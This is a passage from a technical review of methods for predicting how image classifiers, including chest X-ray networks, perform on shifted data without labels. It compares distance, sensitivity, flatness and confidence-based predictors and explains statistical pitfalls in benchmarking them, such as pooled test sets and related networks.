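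The results for 27 ImageNet networks are stronger. Mahbub and Biswas first applied temperature scaling, because STAMP depends on the size of the logits, and excluded networks that needed a temperature above 3.

| Target data | ρ with accuracy | Partial ρ given ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street (homes at different income levels) | 0.940 | 0.804 |
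| ImageNet-A (hard natural photographs) | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.905 | 0.662 |

On Dollar Street, ImageNet accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.902, so even a measure with a large partial correlation can improve the ranking only modestly. The ImageNet version also needs class labels to form its pairs, while the X-ray version needs only information on which images belong to the same patient. This would help a hospital that has patient records but few reliable diagnoses.

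Like other predictors that use only source data, STAMP cannot identify the hospitals where a model will fail. It may also score a network too highly if the network relies on a misleading clue, such as traces of the scanner. Two X-rays of one patient often come from the same scanner, so the network would give them similar outputs. The largest errors in the X-ray ranking had other causes. One network ranked 21 places from its true position because its outputs were unusually stable on the NIH pairs but not on the Vietnamese images. Two others, with very confident outputs, were 20 places off.

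No independent replication of these results is known. Mahbub and Biswas also give conflicting values for some of them. They report the partial correlation for ObjectNet as both 0.949 and 0.935, a difference that matters little. But they report the correlation between STAMP and how far networks deviate from the accuracy line on VinDr-CXR as both 0.411 and 0.702, so it is unclear how much STAMP adds to source performance as a predictor on chest X-rays.

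## Distances between data sets, sensitivity and flatness

Under the Ben-David bound, a network may do badly on target data that is far from the source data. In the 2021 survey, this distance was little help in ranking networks, but other researchers have used distances to predict how one network's accuracy changes between target sets. Theoretical work has suggested two other kinds of predictor: how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes, and how flat the training loss is around the final weights.

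### Fréchet distance and MMD

To compute the Fréchet distance, Deng and Zheng take the features from the layer just before the output and combine their means and covariances as follows:

FD = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

where μ_S and μ_T are the mean features of the source and target images, Σ_S and Σ_T are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to (μ_S − μ_T)² + (σ_S − σ_T)². If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the source data, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the target data, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

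Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from the similarity of pairs of images. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2h²), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With s and s′ as source features and t and t′ as target features,

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

MMD is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as images become more similar within each set than across the sets. It can detect differences that the Fréchet distance misses. Suppose a feature is −1 for half the source images and 1 for the other half, while in the target data it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The means and variances match, so the Fréchet distance is zero, but MMD is positive.

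### From distance to accuracy

Deng and Zheng tested the Fréchet distance on their artificial target sets, 3,000 made from handwritten digits and 1,600 from photographs of twelve kinds of object. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both groups. To predict accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the distance and trained a small neural network whose inputs were the distance, the mean features and a summary of the covariances. The table compares both sets of predictions with the true accuracy on five real data sets. The last column gives a simpler estimate, the share of images with a confidence above 0.7.

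| Target data | True accuracy | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| USPS (digits from post) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% |

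The line's estimate for Caltech is nearly 14 points too low, although the classifier does better there than on any other set. Caltech images mostly show one prominent object against a simple background. This makes them easy to classify but very different from the cluttered source images, so the distance is large. The neural network's estimate was closer, perhaps because some of the artificial sets also had simple backgrounds. Counting confident predictions worked best on the photographs, but only with the right threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the root mean squared error on the photographs from 1.5 to 7.0 points, and a user without target labels could not have known which threshold to choose.

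Distance can also predict accuracy poorly when every shift makes the images harder. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested one network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Two of the corrupted sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other. On two sets with nearly equal MMD, its accuracy was 67% and 48%.

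A distance between data sets counts every change in the features, even in features the classifier doesn't use. Suppose an X-ray network computes two features and predicts pneumonia whenever the first is positive. In the source data, the first feature has a mean of 1.5 for sick patients and −1.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so accuracy is 93%. Two new scanners each add 3 to one feature, so the Fréchet distance from the source data is 9 for both. One scanner changes the second feature, which affects no predictions. The other changes the first feature, so healthy patients now have a mean of 1.5 and the network gets only 7% of them right. If half the patients are healthy, accuracy with this scanner falls to 53%.

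Distances can still be useful despite such cases. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the Fréchet distance had an average ρ of at least 0.97 with error on each of three collections of corrupted images. Stronger corruption usually moves the features further and causes more mistakes. The relation is less reliable across different kinds of shift, which fits Guillory and colleagues' finding that the Fréchet distance did much worse on natural shifts than on corruptions.

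### Projection norm

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, measure distance between the weights of networks instead of between features. Their method has three steps:

1. Classify the target images with the network under evaluation, and treat its predictions as labels.
2. Take the pretrained weights from which that network started, and train a new network on the target images with these labels.
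3. Train a reference network from the same starting weights on an equal number of labelled source images. The projection norm is the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two new networks.

A larger distance predicts a higher error. The method uses only the predicted classes, so making the original network more or less confident does not change the result.

Yu and colleagues use linear models to explain why this can reveal errors that the outputs do not. In a minimal version, the true relation is y = x₁ + x₂, but the only source example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1. Training from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, (1, 0). For a target example (1, c), this model outputs 1 for every c, while the true answer is 1 + c. No score based on the output can therefore reflect the error, which is c.

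Fitting a new model to the same output on the target example gives the weights (1, c)/(1 + c²). Their distance from the original weights is c/√(1 + c²), which is 0.45 for c = 0.5, 0.71 for c = 1 and 0.89 for c = 2. The distance rises with the error. But if the true relation were y = x₁, the original model would be right for every c and the distance would be the same. Yu and colleagues prove a bound that links the distance to the target loss, but they rule out this case by assuming that the true relation is equally strong in the directions that the source data cover and those that the target data cover.

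On corrupted images, the R² between projection norm and error averaged 0.935 for CIFAR-10 and 0.972 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.915 and 0.888 for mean entropy. Most of the gain came from the hardest sets, where confidence and ATC often underestimated the error. Mean entropy ranked the CIFAR-10 sets almost as well as projection norm, with a ρ of 0.989 against 0.991. On a language task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, mean entropy ranked the test sets slightly better than projection norm (0.734 against 0.727).

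Projection norm's prediction errors also differ from those of the output-based scores. On CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues fitted a line to predict the error from each score and compared the residuals. The residuals for entropy, confidence and ATC had pairwise correlations of at least 0.93, but the residuals for projection norm had correlations of only −0.19 to 0.05 with those for the other scores. Combining projection norm with ATC should therefore help, but R² had little room to improve and rose only from 0.978 to 0.982.

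The method needs a fairly large target set. With 100 images instead of 1,000, its R² on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.942 to 0.466. It also tends to overestimate the error when only the class proportions change, because harmless differences between source and target data also move the weights. On images altered by an adversarial attack strong enough to make every prediction wrong, it predicted an error of 28%, while the competing methods predicted errors below 0%.

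### Replacing retraining with gradients

A successor from 2025 avoids the retraining. Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, in *Leveraging Gradient Information for Out-of-Domain Performance Estimations*, ask how far a network's weights would move if one trained it to lower the entropy of its target predictions. With a small learning rate α, the movement over two steps is approximately

θ₀ − θ₂ ≈ α(g₀ + g₁) − α²H₁g₀

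where g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the entropy on two batches of images, and H₁ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, on the second batch. All of them can be computed at the original weights, so no weights have to change. Khramtsova and colleagues use only the last layer, and fit a formula on altered source images with known labels:

accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × norm of the Hessian + w₂ × norm of the gradient

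The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. All the methods except mean confidence and COT used the same altered source images to convert their scores into accuracies.

| Target data | Mean confidence | COT | Fréchet distance | Projection norm | Gradient and Hessian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits (3 sets) | 9.2 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 18.6 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 (3 versions) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
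| CIFAR-10.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 26.7 | 0.9 |
| Camelyon17, iWildCam, FMoW | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| PACS (4 styles) | 6.7 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| DomainNet (6 styles) | 10.1 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 6.8 |

The new method has the lowest average error in every row, though its developers made the comparison. Projection norm correlates closely with error on corrupted images, but a line fitted on those images can still be far off for natural ones, as it was on CIFAR-10.1. The new method is also faster, taking 2 to 5 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 48 to 236 seconds for projection norm.

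This measure uses the gradient of the entropy, which gives it a weakness that projection norm does not have. With two classes and a difference z between the logits, the size of the gradient is |z|p(1 − p), which is 0.20 for z = 1, 0.07 for z = 4 and 0.0005 for z = 10. A network that is very confident on every image therefore has a gradient close to zero, even if its predictions are wrong. Khramtsova and colleagues also note that their altered images represent covariate shift, so the fitted formula may not hold when the relation between image and label changes.

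### How far apart the predicted classes are

Xie and colleagues' own alternative to distance needs no source data. A network can separate the classes well only if their features lie apart, so they group the target images by predicted class and measure how widely the groups spread:

dispersion score = log( Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (K − 1) )

Here μ_j is the mean feature vector of the m_j images that the network assigns to class j, μ is the mean over all images, and K is the number of classes. For 100 images in two equal groups whose centres are 4 apart, each centre is 2 from the overall mean and the score is log 400, or 6.0. If blur halves the distance between the groups, the score drops to 4.6.

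The table gives the average R² with error over three network designs, using corrupted versions of each data set.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean entropy | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.650 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| Projection norm | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Dispersion score | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.970 |

The dispersion score matches projection norm overall but takes about 11 seconds per target set instead of more than 300. Xie and colleagues found that it worked well with only 50 images. The compactness of each group, by contrast, had little relation to error.

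Doubling every feature value raises the score by log 4 without changing how well the classes are separated, so a difference in score between networks could reflect only the scale of their features. The score also grows with the number of images, so target sets should be the same size. Images that move deep into the wrong group can keep the groups far apart and so hide the errors.

Khramtsova and colleagues found the score's estimates unsatisfactory on natural shifts. Its high correlation on corrupted images did not hold on CIFAR-10.1, and the same was true of projection norm.

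### Sensitivity to inputs and weights

Vedantam and colleagues included three measures of sensitivity in their survey. The Jacobian norm describes how much a network's outputs f_k change when the pixel values x_j change slightly:

Jacobian norm = √( Σ_k Σ_j (∂f_k/∂x_j)² )

The measure is the average of this quantity over a data set. A high value means a little noise can change the outputs a lot. The measure resembles neighbourhood invariance but uses tiny changes instead of visible ones, so it gives little information about what happens when the whole background changes.

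The Jacobian norm also depends on confidence when it is computed from probabilities. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A confident network can therefore have a low Jacobian norm whether it is right or wrong. Entropy also depends on confidence, which might help explain why both measures did well on the rotated digits in the 2021 survey.

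The mixup measure blends two images and compares the output for the blend with the same blend of the two outputs:

mixup = ‖f(λx + (1 − λ)x′) − [λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(x′)]‖

Suppose a network gives two X-rays pneumonia probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If its output changed evenly between them, an equal blend of the two images would get 0.5. If the blend gets 0.8, the difference is 0.3. Mixup uses this difference to detect abrupt changes in output between images, on the theory that smoother networks generalise better. But any network that makes confident predictions for both healthy and sick patients must change its output somewhere between them, so a high value is not necessarily a fault.

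Fisher alignment concerns changes to the weights and uses the Fisher information matrix F. This is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights and y is a label drawn from the network's own probabilities. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities is about ½δᵀFδ. The predictions are therefore most sensitive to weight changes along the leading eigenvectors of F.

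Comparing these directions for source and target images requires no target labels and shows whether the network relies on the same combinations of weights for both. Low alignment suggests that predictions on the target images depend on weights that training on the source data hardly constrained. High alignment is less informative, because a network that predicts hair colour from sex may use much the same weights for blond men as for everyone else. Vedantam and colleagues' abstract lists Fisher information and MMD alongside entropy as good predictors, but neither alone predicted accuracy nearly as well as entropy.

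### Flat and sharp minima

Sharpness measures how much the training loss L rises when the weights θ move a short distance ρ in the direction of steepest increase:

sharpness = L(θ + ρu) − L(θ), with u = ∇L/‖∇L‖

A related measure is the largest eigenvalue h of the Hessian of the training loss. At a minimum, moving the weights by ε along the corresponding eigenvector raises the loss by about ½hε². With ε = 0.1, the increase is 0.005 if h is 1, and 0.5 if h is 100. The best weights for new data probably differ slightly from the best weights for the training data, and in a flat region, where h is small, this difference would raise the loss only slightly.

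A problem with sharpness is that it can differ between networks that make identical predictions. For example, suppose a model with weights a and b outputs abx and has the loss ½(ab − 1)². All models with ab = 1 make the same predictions, so they generalise equally well. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at these points is a² + b², which is 2 for a = b = 1 and about 100 for a = 10 and b = 0.1.

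Interest in flatness as a predictor grew out of work on in-distribution data. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared 40 measures. Some sharpness measures did well, as did PAC-Bayes bounds, which give an upper limit on a network's error after random noise is added to its weights. Measures based on the size of the weights often did poorly, and some correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction. Dziugaite and colleagues later criticised the study's reliance on averages.

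### A test of 40 measures under shift

Nakai and colleagues extended this work to shifted data in February 2026. They trained networks with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and computed over 40 measures from the trained networks and their training data. On CIFAR-10, they used three small to medium network designs and varied the learning rate, batch size, optimiser, dropout and weight decay. They tested these on held-out CIFAR-10 images and on two collections of artificially altered ones, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P. For PACS and VLCS, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and held out one environment at a time.

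Nakai and colleagues tried to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on the test data. They used two main statistics. The first is Kendall's τ between the measure and the gap, computed within groups of networks that differ in only one setting and then averaged over all such groups. This stops a measure from scoring well just because it reflects, say, the choice of optimiser. The second is the sign error, the share of pairs in which the measure and the gap rank two networks in opposite orders. They computed it separately for each change of one setting and looked at the worst cases as well as the average, as Dziugaite and colleagues had recommended.

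On CIFAR-10, sharper networks mostly had larger gaps, and the correlation was often stronger on the altered images than on the ordinary ones. Calibration error and gradient-based measures had weak or mixed correlations with the gap on ordinary images but mostly positive ones on altered images. Most measures made many sign errors when only the learning rate varied. Nakai and colleagues calculated how much knowing each measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, after accounting for the training settings. The largest reduction was 7.4%, for a version of sharpness on CIFAR-10-P.

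The results for PACS and VLCS were quite different. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the gap, over all settings. "Familiar" means test data from the training environments, and "new" means data from the environment left out.

| Measure | PACS, familiar | PACS, new | VLCS, familiar | VLCS, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
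| Sharpness | −0.31 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Variation in gradients between batches | −0.64 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.30 |
| Distance of weights from starting point | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Sharper networks now tended to have smaller gaps. Adaptive sharpness, the largest increase in loss per unit of distance over several step sizes, was an exception, but it correlated weakly with the gap in new environments. Calibration error also correlated weakly with that gap, with opposite signs for the two data sets.

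Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network starts in a flat region and may have to move to a sharper minimum within it to adapt to a specific task. They did not test this. The shift to new environments can't explain the reversal by itself, because the correlations were already negative on familiar data. The CIFAR-10 networks also differed from the others in design, pretraining and training procedure, any of which could have contributed to the reversal.

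The evidence for the reversal is also much weaker than the 10,000 configurations suggest. For PACS and VLCS, Nakai and colleagues combined four learning rates with three values of weight decay and used a single random seed, which gives 12 networks per left-out environment and 96 in total. With 12 networks, the τ of an uninformative measure would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.22. Averaging over four environments reduces this variation, but by less than averaging over four independent experiments would, because the same 12 settings are used in every environment.

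### A small gap does not mean high accuracy

A measure can predict the generalisation gap perfectly and still rank networks in the wrong order of accuracy:

| Network | Training accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 80% | 19 points |
| B | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

Ranking by the smallest gap puts B first, although A's accuracy is ten points higher. B has a small gap mainly because it learned its training data poorly. Ranking by gap and ranking by accuracy are guaranteed to agree only if all the networks have the same training accuracy. Nakai and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps with a wide range of settings, so training accuracy probably varied.

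Such variation might even have caused the reversal on PACS and VLCS. A network trained with a very low learning rate stays closer to its starting weights and may not finish fitting the training data. Its training accuracy would then be low, and its gap therefore small. Its gradients would still be large, and so would the curvature of the loss, which shrinks as a network becomes confident on its training images. Sharper networks would then have smaller gaps even if sharpness did not improve accuracy on new data. This would also fit the positive correlation between the gap and the distance from the starting weights.

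The correlations that Nakai and colleagues report are therefore not comparable with those in the 2021 survey, which used out-of-distribution error. In principle, a developer could estimate out-of-distribution accuracy by subtracting a predicted gap from the known training accuracy, but that requires a prediction of the gap in percentage points, not just a ranking.

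## Comparing the predictors, and how a high correlation can mislead

Researchers usually test a new predictor on networks and data sets they choose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. ODP-Bench, which Yu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, applies ten methods to a shared collection of 1,444 trained networks and 29 target data sets, 27 of images and two of text.

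### Ten methods on the same networks

Yu and colleagues rank the networks separately for each target set and compute Spearman's ρ between the ranking and the true accuracies. Where a data set has several target environments, they average ρ across them. The networks differ in design. For ImageNet, for example, they are 109 public classifiers from the Torchvision library.

The ten methods in the benchmark are ATC, DoC, the nuclear norm, MaNo, COT, COTT, the dispersion score, neighbourhood invariance, agreement on the line, and meta-distribution energy (MDE), which averages a score computed from all the logits of each image. The benchmark leaves out methods that require further training, such as projection norm.

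The table averages the results for six of the methods by type of shift, weighting each target set equally. The last column counts how many results across all ten methods exceed 0.7, the level that Yu and colleagues call effective.

| Type of shift | Sets | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Invariance | Dispersion | DoC | Above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial corruption | 4 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 24 of 40 |
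| Background (NICO++) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Image style | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 20 of 50 |
| Data collection | 8 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 26 of 79 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 5 of 30 |
| Subpopulation | 3 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.85 | −0.32 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 2 of 30 |
| Other | 5 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.30 | −0.23 | 16 of 49 |
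| All | 29 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 102 of 288 |

Nine of the ten methods exceed 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, but none does on iWildCam, Terra Incognita or CelebA. ATC drops from 0.951 on CIFAR-10-C to 0.052 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, and agreement drops from 0.991 to −0.530. Developers have mostly tested such methods on artificially corrupted images, which are among the easiest cases.

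Natural shifts aren't always hard for these methods. The photographs in NICO++ have very varied backgrounds, yet nine methods exceed 0.7 there too. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift in NICO++ is mostly covariate shift, with little change in the relation between image and label. The severity of the shift also matters, as neighbourhood invariance ranked networks less well on corrupted ImageNet images when the corruption was stronger.

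MDE has a ρ of −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.888 on RxRx1, the microscope images of cells. Reversing its sign would give a good ranking on both sets but a worse one on CheXpert, where MDE's original ρ is 0.535.

The benchmark also supports Kirsch and Gal's view that agreement can predict accuracy without the calibration its theory assumes. The networks were much worse calibrated on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, but agreement ranked them better on RxRx1 (0.979 against 0.926).

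Some results conflict with other studies. The nuclear norm had an average ρ of 0.935 on the ImageNet target sets in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, but only 0.260 on ImageNet-V2 in ODP-Bench. The two studies used different public classifiers. Torchvision includes networks trained with and without label smoothing, which may have affected their confidence more than their accuracy. ATC reached 0.99 on ImageNet-V2 in both studies.

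DoC also did much worse than in that comparison. Yu and colleagues describe it as the change in mean confidence from source to target data, and their description leaves out the source accuracy that the original method starts from. If they scored it that way, a poor network with low confidence on the source data would rank high because its confidence could not fall much. That could explain DoC's ρ of −0.738 on RxRx1, where most networks have very low accuracy.

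### Why the methods fail on subpopulation shifts

The three sets with subpopulation shifts contain blond men (CelebA), waterbirds photographed on land (Waterbirds) and sick women (CheXpert). Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence caused by spurious correlations, such as the one between sex and hair colour.

All the images in each of these sets also have the same correct label, so accuracy in CelebA is the share of the photographs that a network classifies as blond. Confidence and entropy don't depend on which class a network predicts, so they can't distinguish a network that is always right on such a set from an equally confident one that is always wrong. If most networks get fewer than half the photographs right, the better ones will be closer to an even split between the classes and so look less certain.

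A target set with a single label is enough to reverse COT's ranking of the networks. If 15% of the source photographs show blond people, COT has to assign "blond" to 15% of the target photographs and "not blond" to the rest. It therefore estimates an accuracy of 15% for a network that confidently classifies everyone as blond, and 85% for one that confidently classifies no one as blond. The true accuracies are 100% and 0%, because everyone in the target photographs is blond. COT's ρ is −0.922 on CelebA and −0.960 on Waterbirds. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COT and COTT assume only a small change in class proportions.

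To test whether spurious correlations caused the other failures, Yu and colleagues ranked the networks separately on each of the seven categories in PACS. These subsets also contain only one class each, but they were not built to have a strong spurious correlation. The researchers tested five methods that do not need a mix of classes: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. The average ρ of the five was between 0.637 and 0.786 for every category, compared with 0.718 for PACS as a whole.

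A single class is therefore not enough to make these five methods fail, which suggests that spurious correlations are an important cause. But PACS differs in other ways from the three sets on which they failed. It has seven classes instead of two, so a misclassified image can end up in any of six wrong classes. A more direct test would be to train networks on a version of CelebA in which sex and hair colour are unrelated, then rank them on the same photographs of blond men.

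The CelebA target set is also small, with only 180 photographs. A measured accuracy near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is enough to put networks with similar accuracy in the wrong order.

### The missing baselines

ODP-Bench reports neither in-distribution accuracy nor plain mean entropy, the two best predictors in the 2021 survey. It therefore cannot confirm or refute the survey's ranking, even though both papers use the PACS and VLCS datasets.

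The omission also makes the benchmark's results harder to interpret. ATC, agreement and COTT have the highest average scores, and all three use labelled source data to correct their estimates. As in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, part of their success may come from in-distribution accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, where Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect line, these three methods score at least 0.986, while the dispersion score, which uses no source labels, scores 0.323. On Camelyon17, where in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy poorly, ATC scores 0.296 and agreement −0.637. But COTT scores 0.668, so in-distribution accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

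Other large comparisons include only one of the two baselines. Deng and colleagues included mean entropy, and Wenzel and colleagues included in-distribution accuracy.

### Pooling different test sets

A predictor can have a high correlation over several test sets combined and still rank the networks backwards on each of them. Suppose three networks have these results on an easy set and a hard set:

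| Test set | Network | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Mean entropy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by low entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | A | 95% | 90% | 0.30 | 1 | 3 |
| Easy | B | 93% | 88% | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | C | 91% | 86% | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard | A | 95% | 60% | 0.80 | 4 | 6 |
| Hard | B | 93% | 58% | 0.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard | C | 91% | 56% | 0.70 | 6 | 4 |

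Within each set, the most accurate network has the highest entropy, so ranking by low entropy gives a ρ of −1. Across all six results pooled together, the squared rank differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. The pooled ρ is positive only because entropy is higher on the hard set than on the easy one. With ten such sets, each harder than the last and with no overlap in accuracy or entropy between sets, the pooled ρ would be 0.98.

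In-distribution accuracy ranks the three networks perfectly within each set. But each network's in-distribution accuracy is the same for both sets, so the pooled ρ is only 0.48. Someone comparing the pooled values would prefer entropy, even though choosing a network by entropy gives the worst of the three on each set.

Vedantam and colleagues probably pooled two target environments in most of their rankings. Their results may be less misleading than the example, but entropy's lead of 0.022 is small compared with the distortion that pooling can cause.

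### Outliers and failed networks

ODP-Bench contains real examples of the problems with R² described earlier. On the Office-Home photographs, MaNo has an R² of 0.912 because of a few networks with accuracy below 40%, but its ρ is only 0.475. On the PACS paintings, MDE has an R² of 0.881 but a ρ of −0.911. On the Office-Home product images, where the relation is curved, the dispersion score has an R² of 0.475 but a ρ of 0.793.

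Rank correlation limits the effect of a single extreme value, but a group of failed networks can still raise it. Suppose ten of thirty candidates have failed completely, and a score separates them from the other twenty but orders the networks within each group at random. Its expected ρ is

3 × 10 × 20 / (30² − 1) = 0.67

The score is useless for choosing among the twenty good networks. If the failed networks also do badly on source data, a developer could find them just by checking their accuracy there.

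### Results for a single network design

Yu and colleagues note that some earlier studies computed correlations only among networks of the same design, and that most of these correlations exceeded 0.95. Such results may not hold when networks of different designs are pooled. Xie and colleagues reported an R² of 0.970 for the dispersion score on corrupted TinyImageNet images, averaged over three designs that they analysed separately. In ODP-Bench, which compares networks of different designs together, the score's ρ on such images is 0.274.

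Xie and colleagues followed each network across many levels and types of corruption, whereas Yu and colleagues ranked different networks on the strongest corruption only. The gap between the two figures is still much too large to take the first as evidence that the score can rank different networks. The gap may be partly because the score depends on the scale of the features, which differs between designs.

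### A narrow range of accuracies

A correlation drops when the networks are similar, even if the predictor's errors stay the same size, as with the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' test on NICO++ images of water and outdoor scenes, ATC had a ρ of 0.952 over all the networks but only 0.455 among the ten it rated highest. Eight of those ten were in the actual top ten, so ATC was good for making a shortlist but ordered the networks within it much less well.

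On ImageNet-A, where most networks do badly, MaNo showed the reverse. Its ρ was 0.417 over all 109 networks but 0.927 among the eleven it rated highest, nine of which were among the eleven most accurate. (Yu and colleagues report 0.209 for MaNo on this set in their main results and don't explain the difference.) A method with a low overall ρ can therefore still be useful if its mistakes are mostly among networks that nobody would choose.

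Vedantam and colleagues deliberately trained networks of very different quality. Correlations across such a varied set will tend to be higher than those a hospital would see among thirty carefully trained candidates.

### Related networks

Standard calculations of statistical uncertainty treat every network as an independent observation. For PACS, CelebA and several other datasets in ODP-Bench, each ranking contains thirty networks, produced by combining two designs, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. If the seed makes little difference, the ranking mostly compares six kinds of network.

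ATC has a ρ of 0.392 on CelebA. An uninformative score would reach a ρ at least that high by chance about 2% of the time with thirty independent networks, and about 20% of the time with six.

Mahbub and Biswas checked their ImageNet results for STAMP in two ways. First, they removed each of the 27 networks in turn, and the ρ for ObjectNet stayed between 0.982 and 0.988. This rules out dependence on a single network but not on a family of networks, because removing one ResNet leaves the others in. Second, they kept only one network from each of ten families, and the correlation, apparently for ObjectNet again, was 0.986. The second check is more informative, though it uses only ten networks.

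### Picking the winner from many measures

If researchers try enough measures, some will correlate with accuracy by chance. For thirty independent networks, the ρ of an uninformative measure varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The highest ρ among forty such measures, all unrelated to each other, would average about 0.40, or about 0.45 if the researchers could also reverse signs after seeing the results. Real measures are often variants of each other, so the effect is smaller in practice.

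Vedantam and colleagues reported only the best member of each family of measures, but they trained enough networks that chance alone is unlikely to explain their strongest results. Still, the measures that did best on their three data sets may not suit X-rays.

In ODP-Bench, choosing the best of the ten methods for each target set with hindsight gives an average ρ of 0.85, while the best single method, ATC, averages 0.68. A user without labels can't choose this way. DoC, for example, is the best method on Waterbirds, with 0.825, but scores −0.752 on CheXpert.

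Even on one data set, the ranking of methods can change with how the networks were trained. With ordinary training on PACS, MaNo's ρ is 0.489, and only MDE's is lower. With RSC, a training method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, MaNo's ρ rises to 0.788, second only to agreement's.

Comparisons can also be unfair because the predictors are tested on different networks. Mahbub and Biswas scored STAMP on 44 X-ray networks but some of its competitors on as few as 31. Over the four hospital data sets, STAMP had an average ρ of 0.715 on the 44 networks, and a simpler variant that measures stability under rotation had 0.709 on 31. On the Vietnamese images, STAMP had a correlation of 0.855 for all 44 networks, and the rotation variant had 0.860. STAMP's correlation was 0.820 among the 31 networks trained in the usual way on labelled X-rays. If the 0.820 and the 0.860 are for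 the same networks and images, the rotation variant was better there.

### Whether a predictor adds anything

A measure can correlate with out-of-distribution accuracy only because good networks tend to do well on everything. Partial correlation, which Mahbub and Biswas used for STAMP, tests whether it has any further connection. For one target set, the steps are:

1. Fit a line or curve that predicts each network's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy. The residual is the difference between actual and predicted accuracy.
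2. Do the same for the measure, predicting it from in-distribution accuracy.
3. Compute the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

A positive result means that, among networks with similar in-distribution accuracy, those with a higher value of the measure tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

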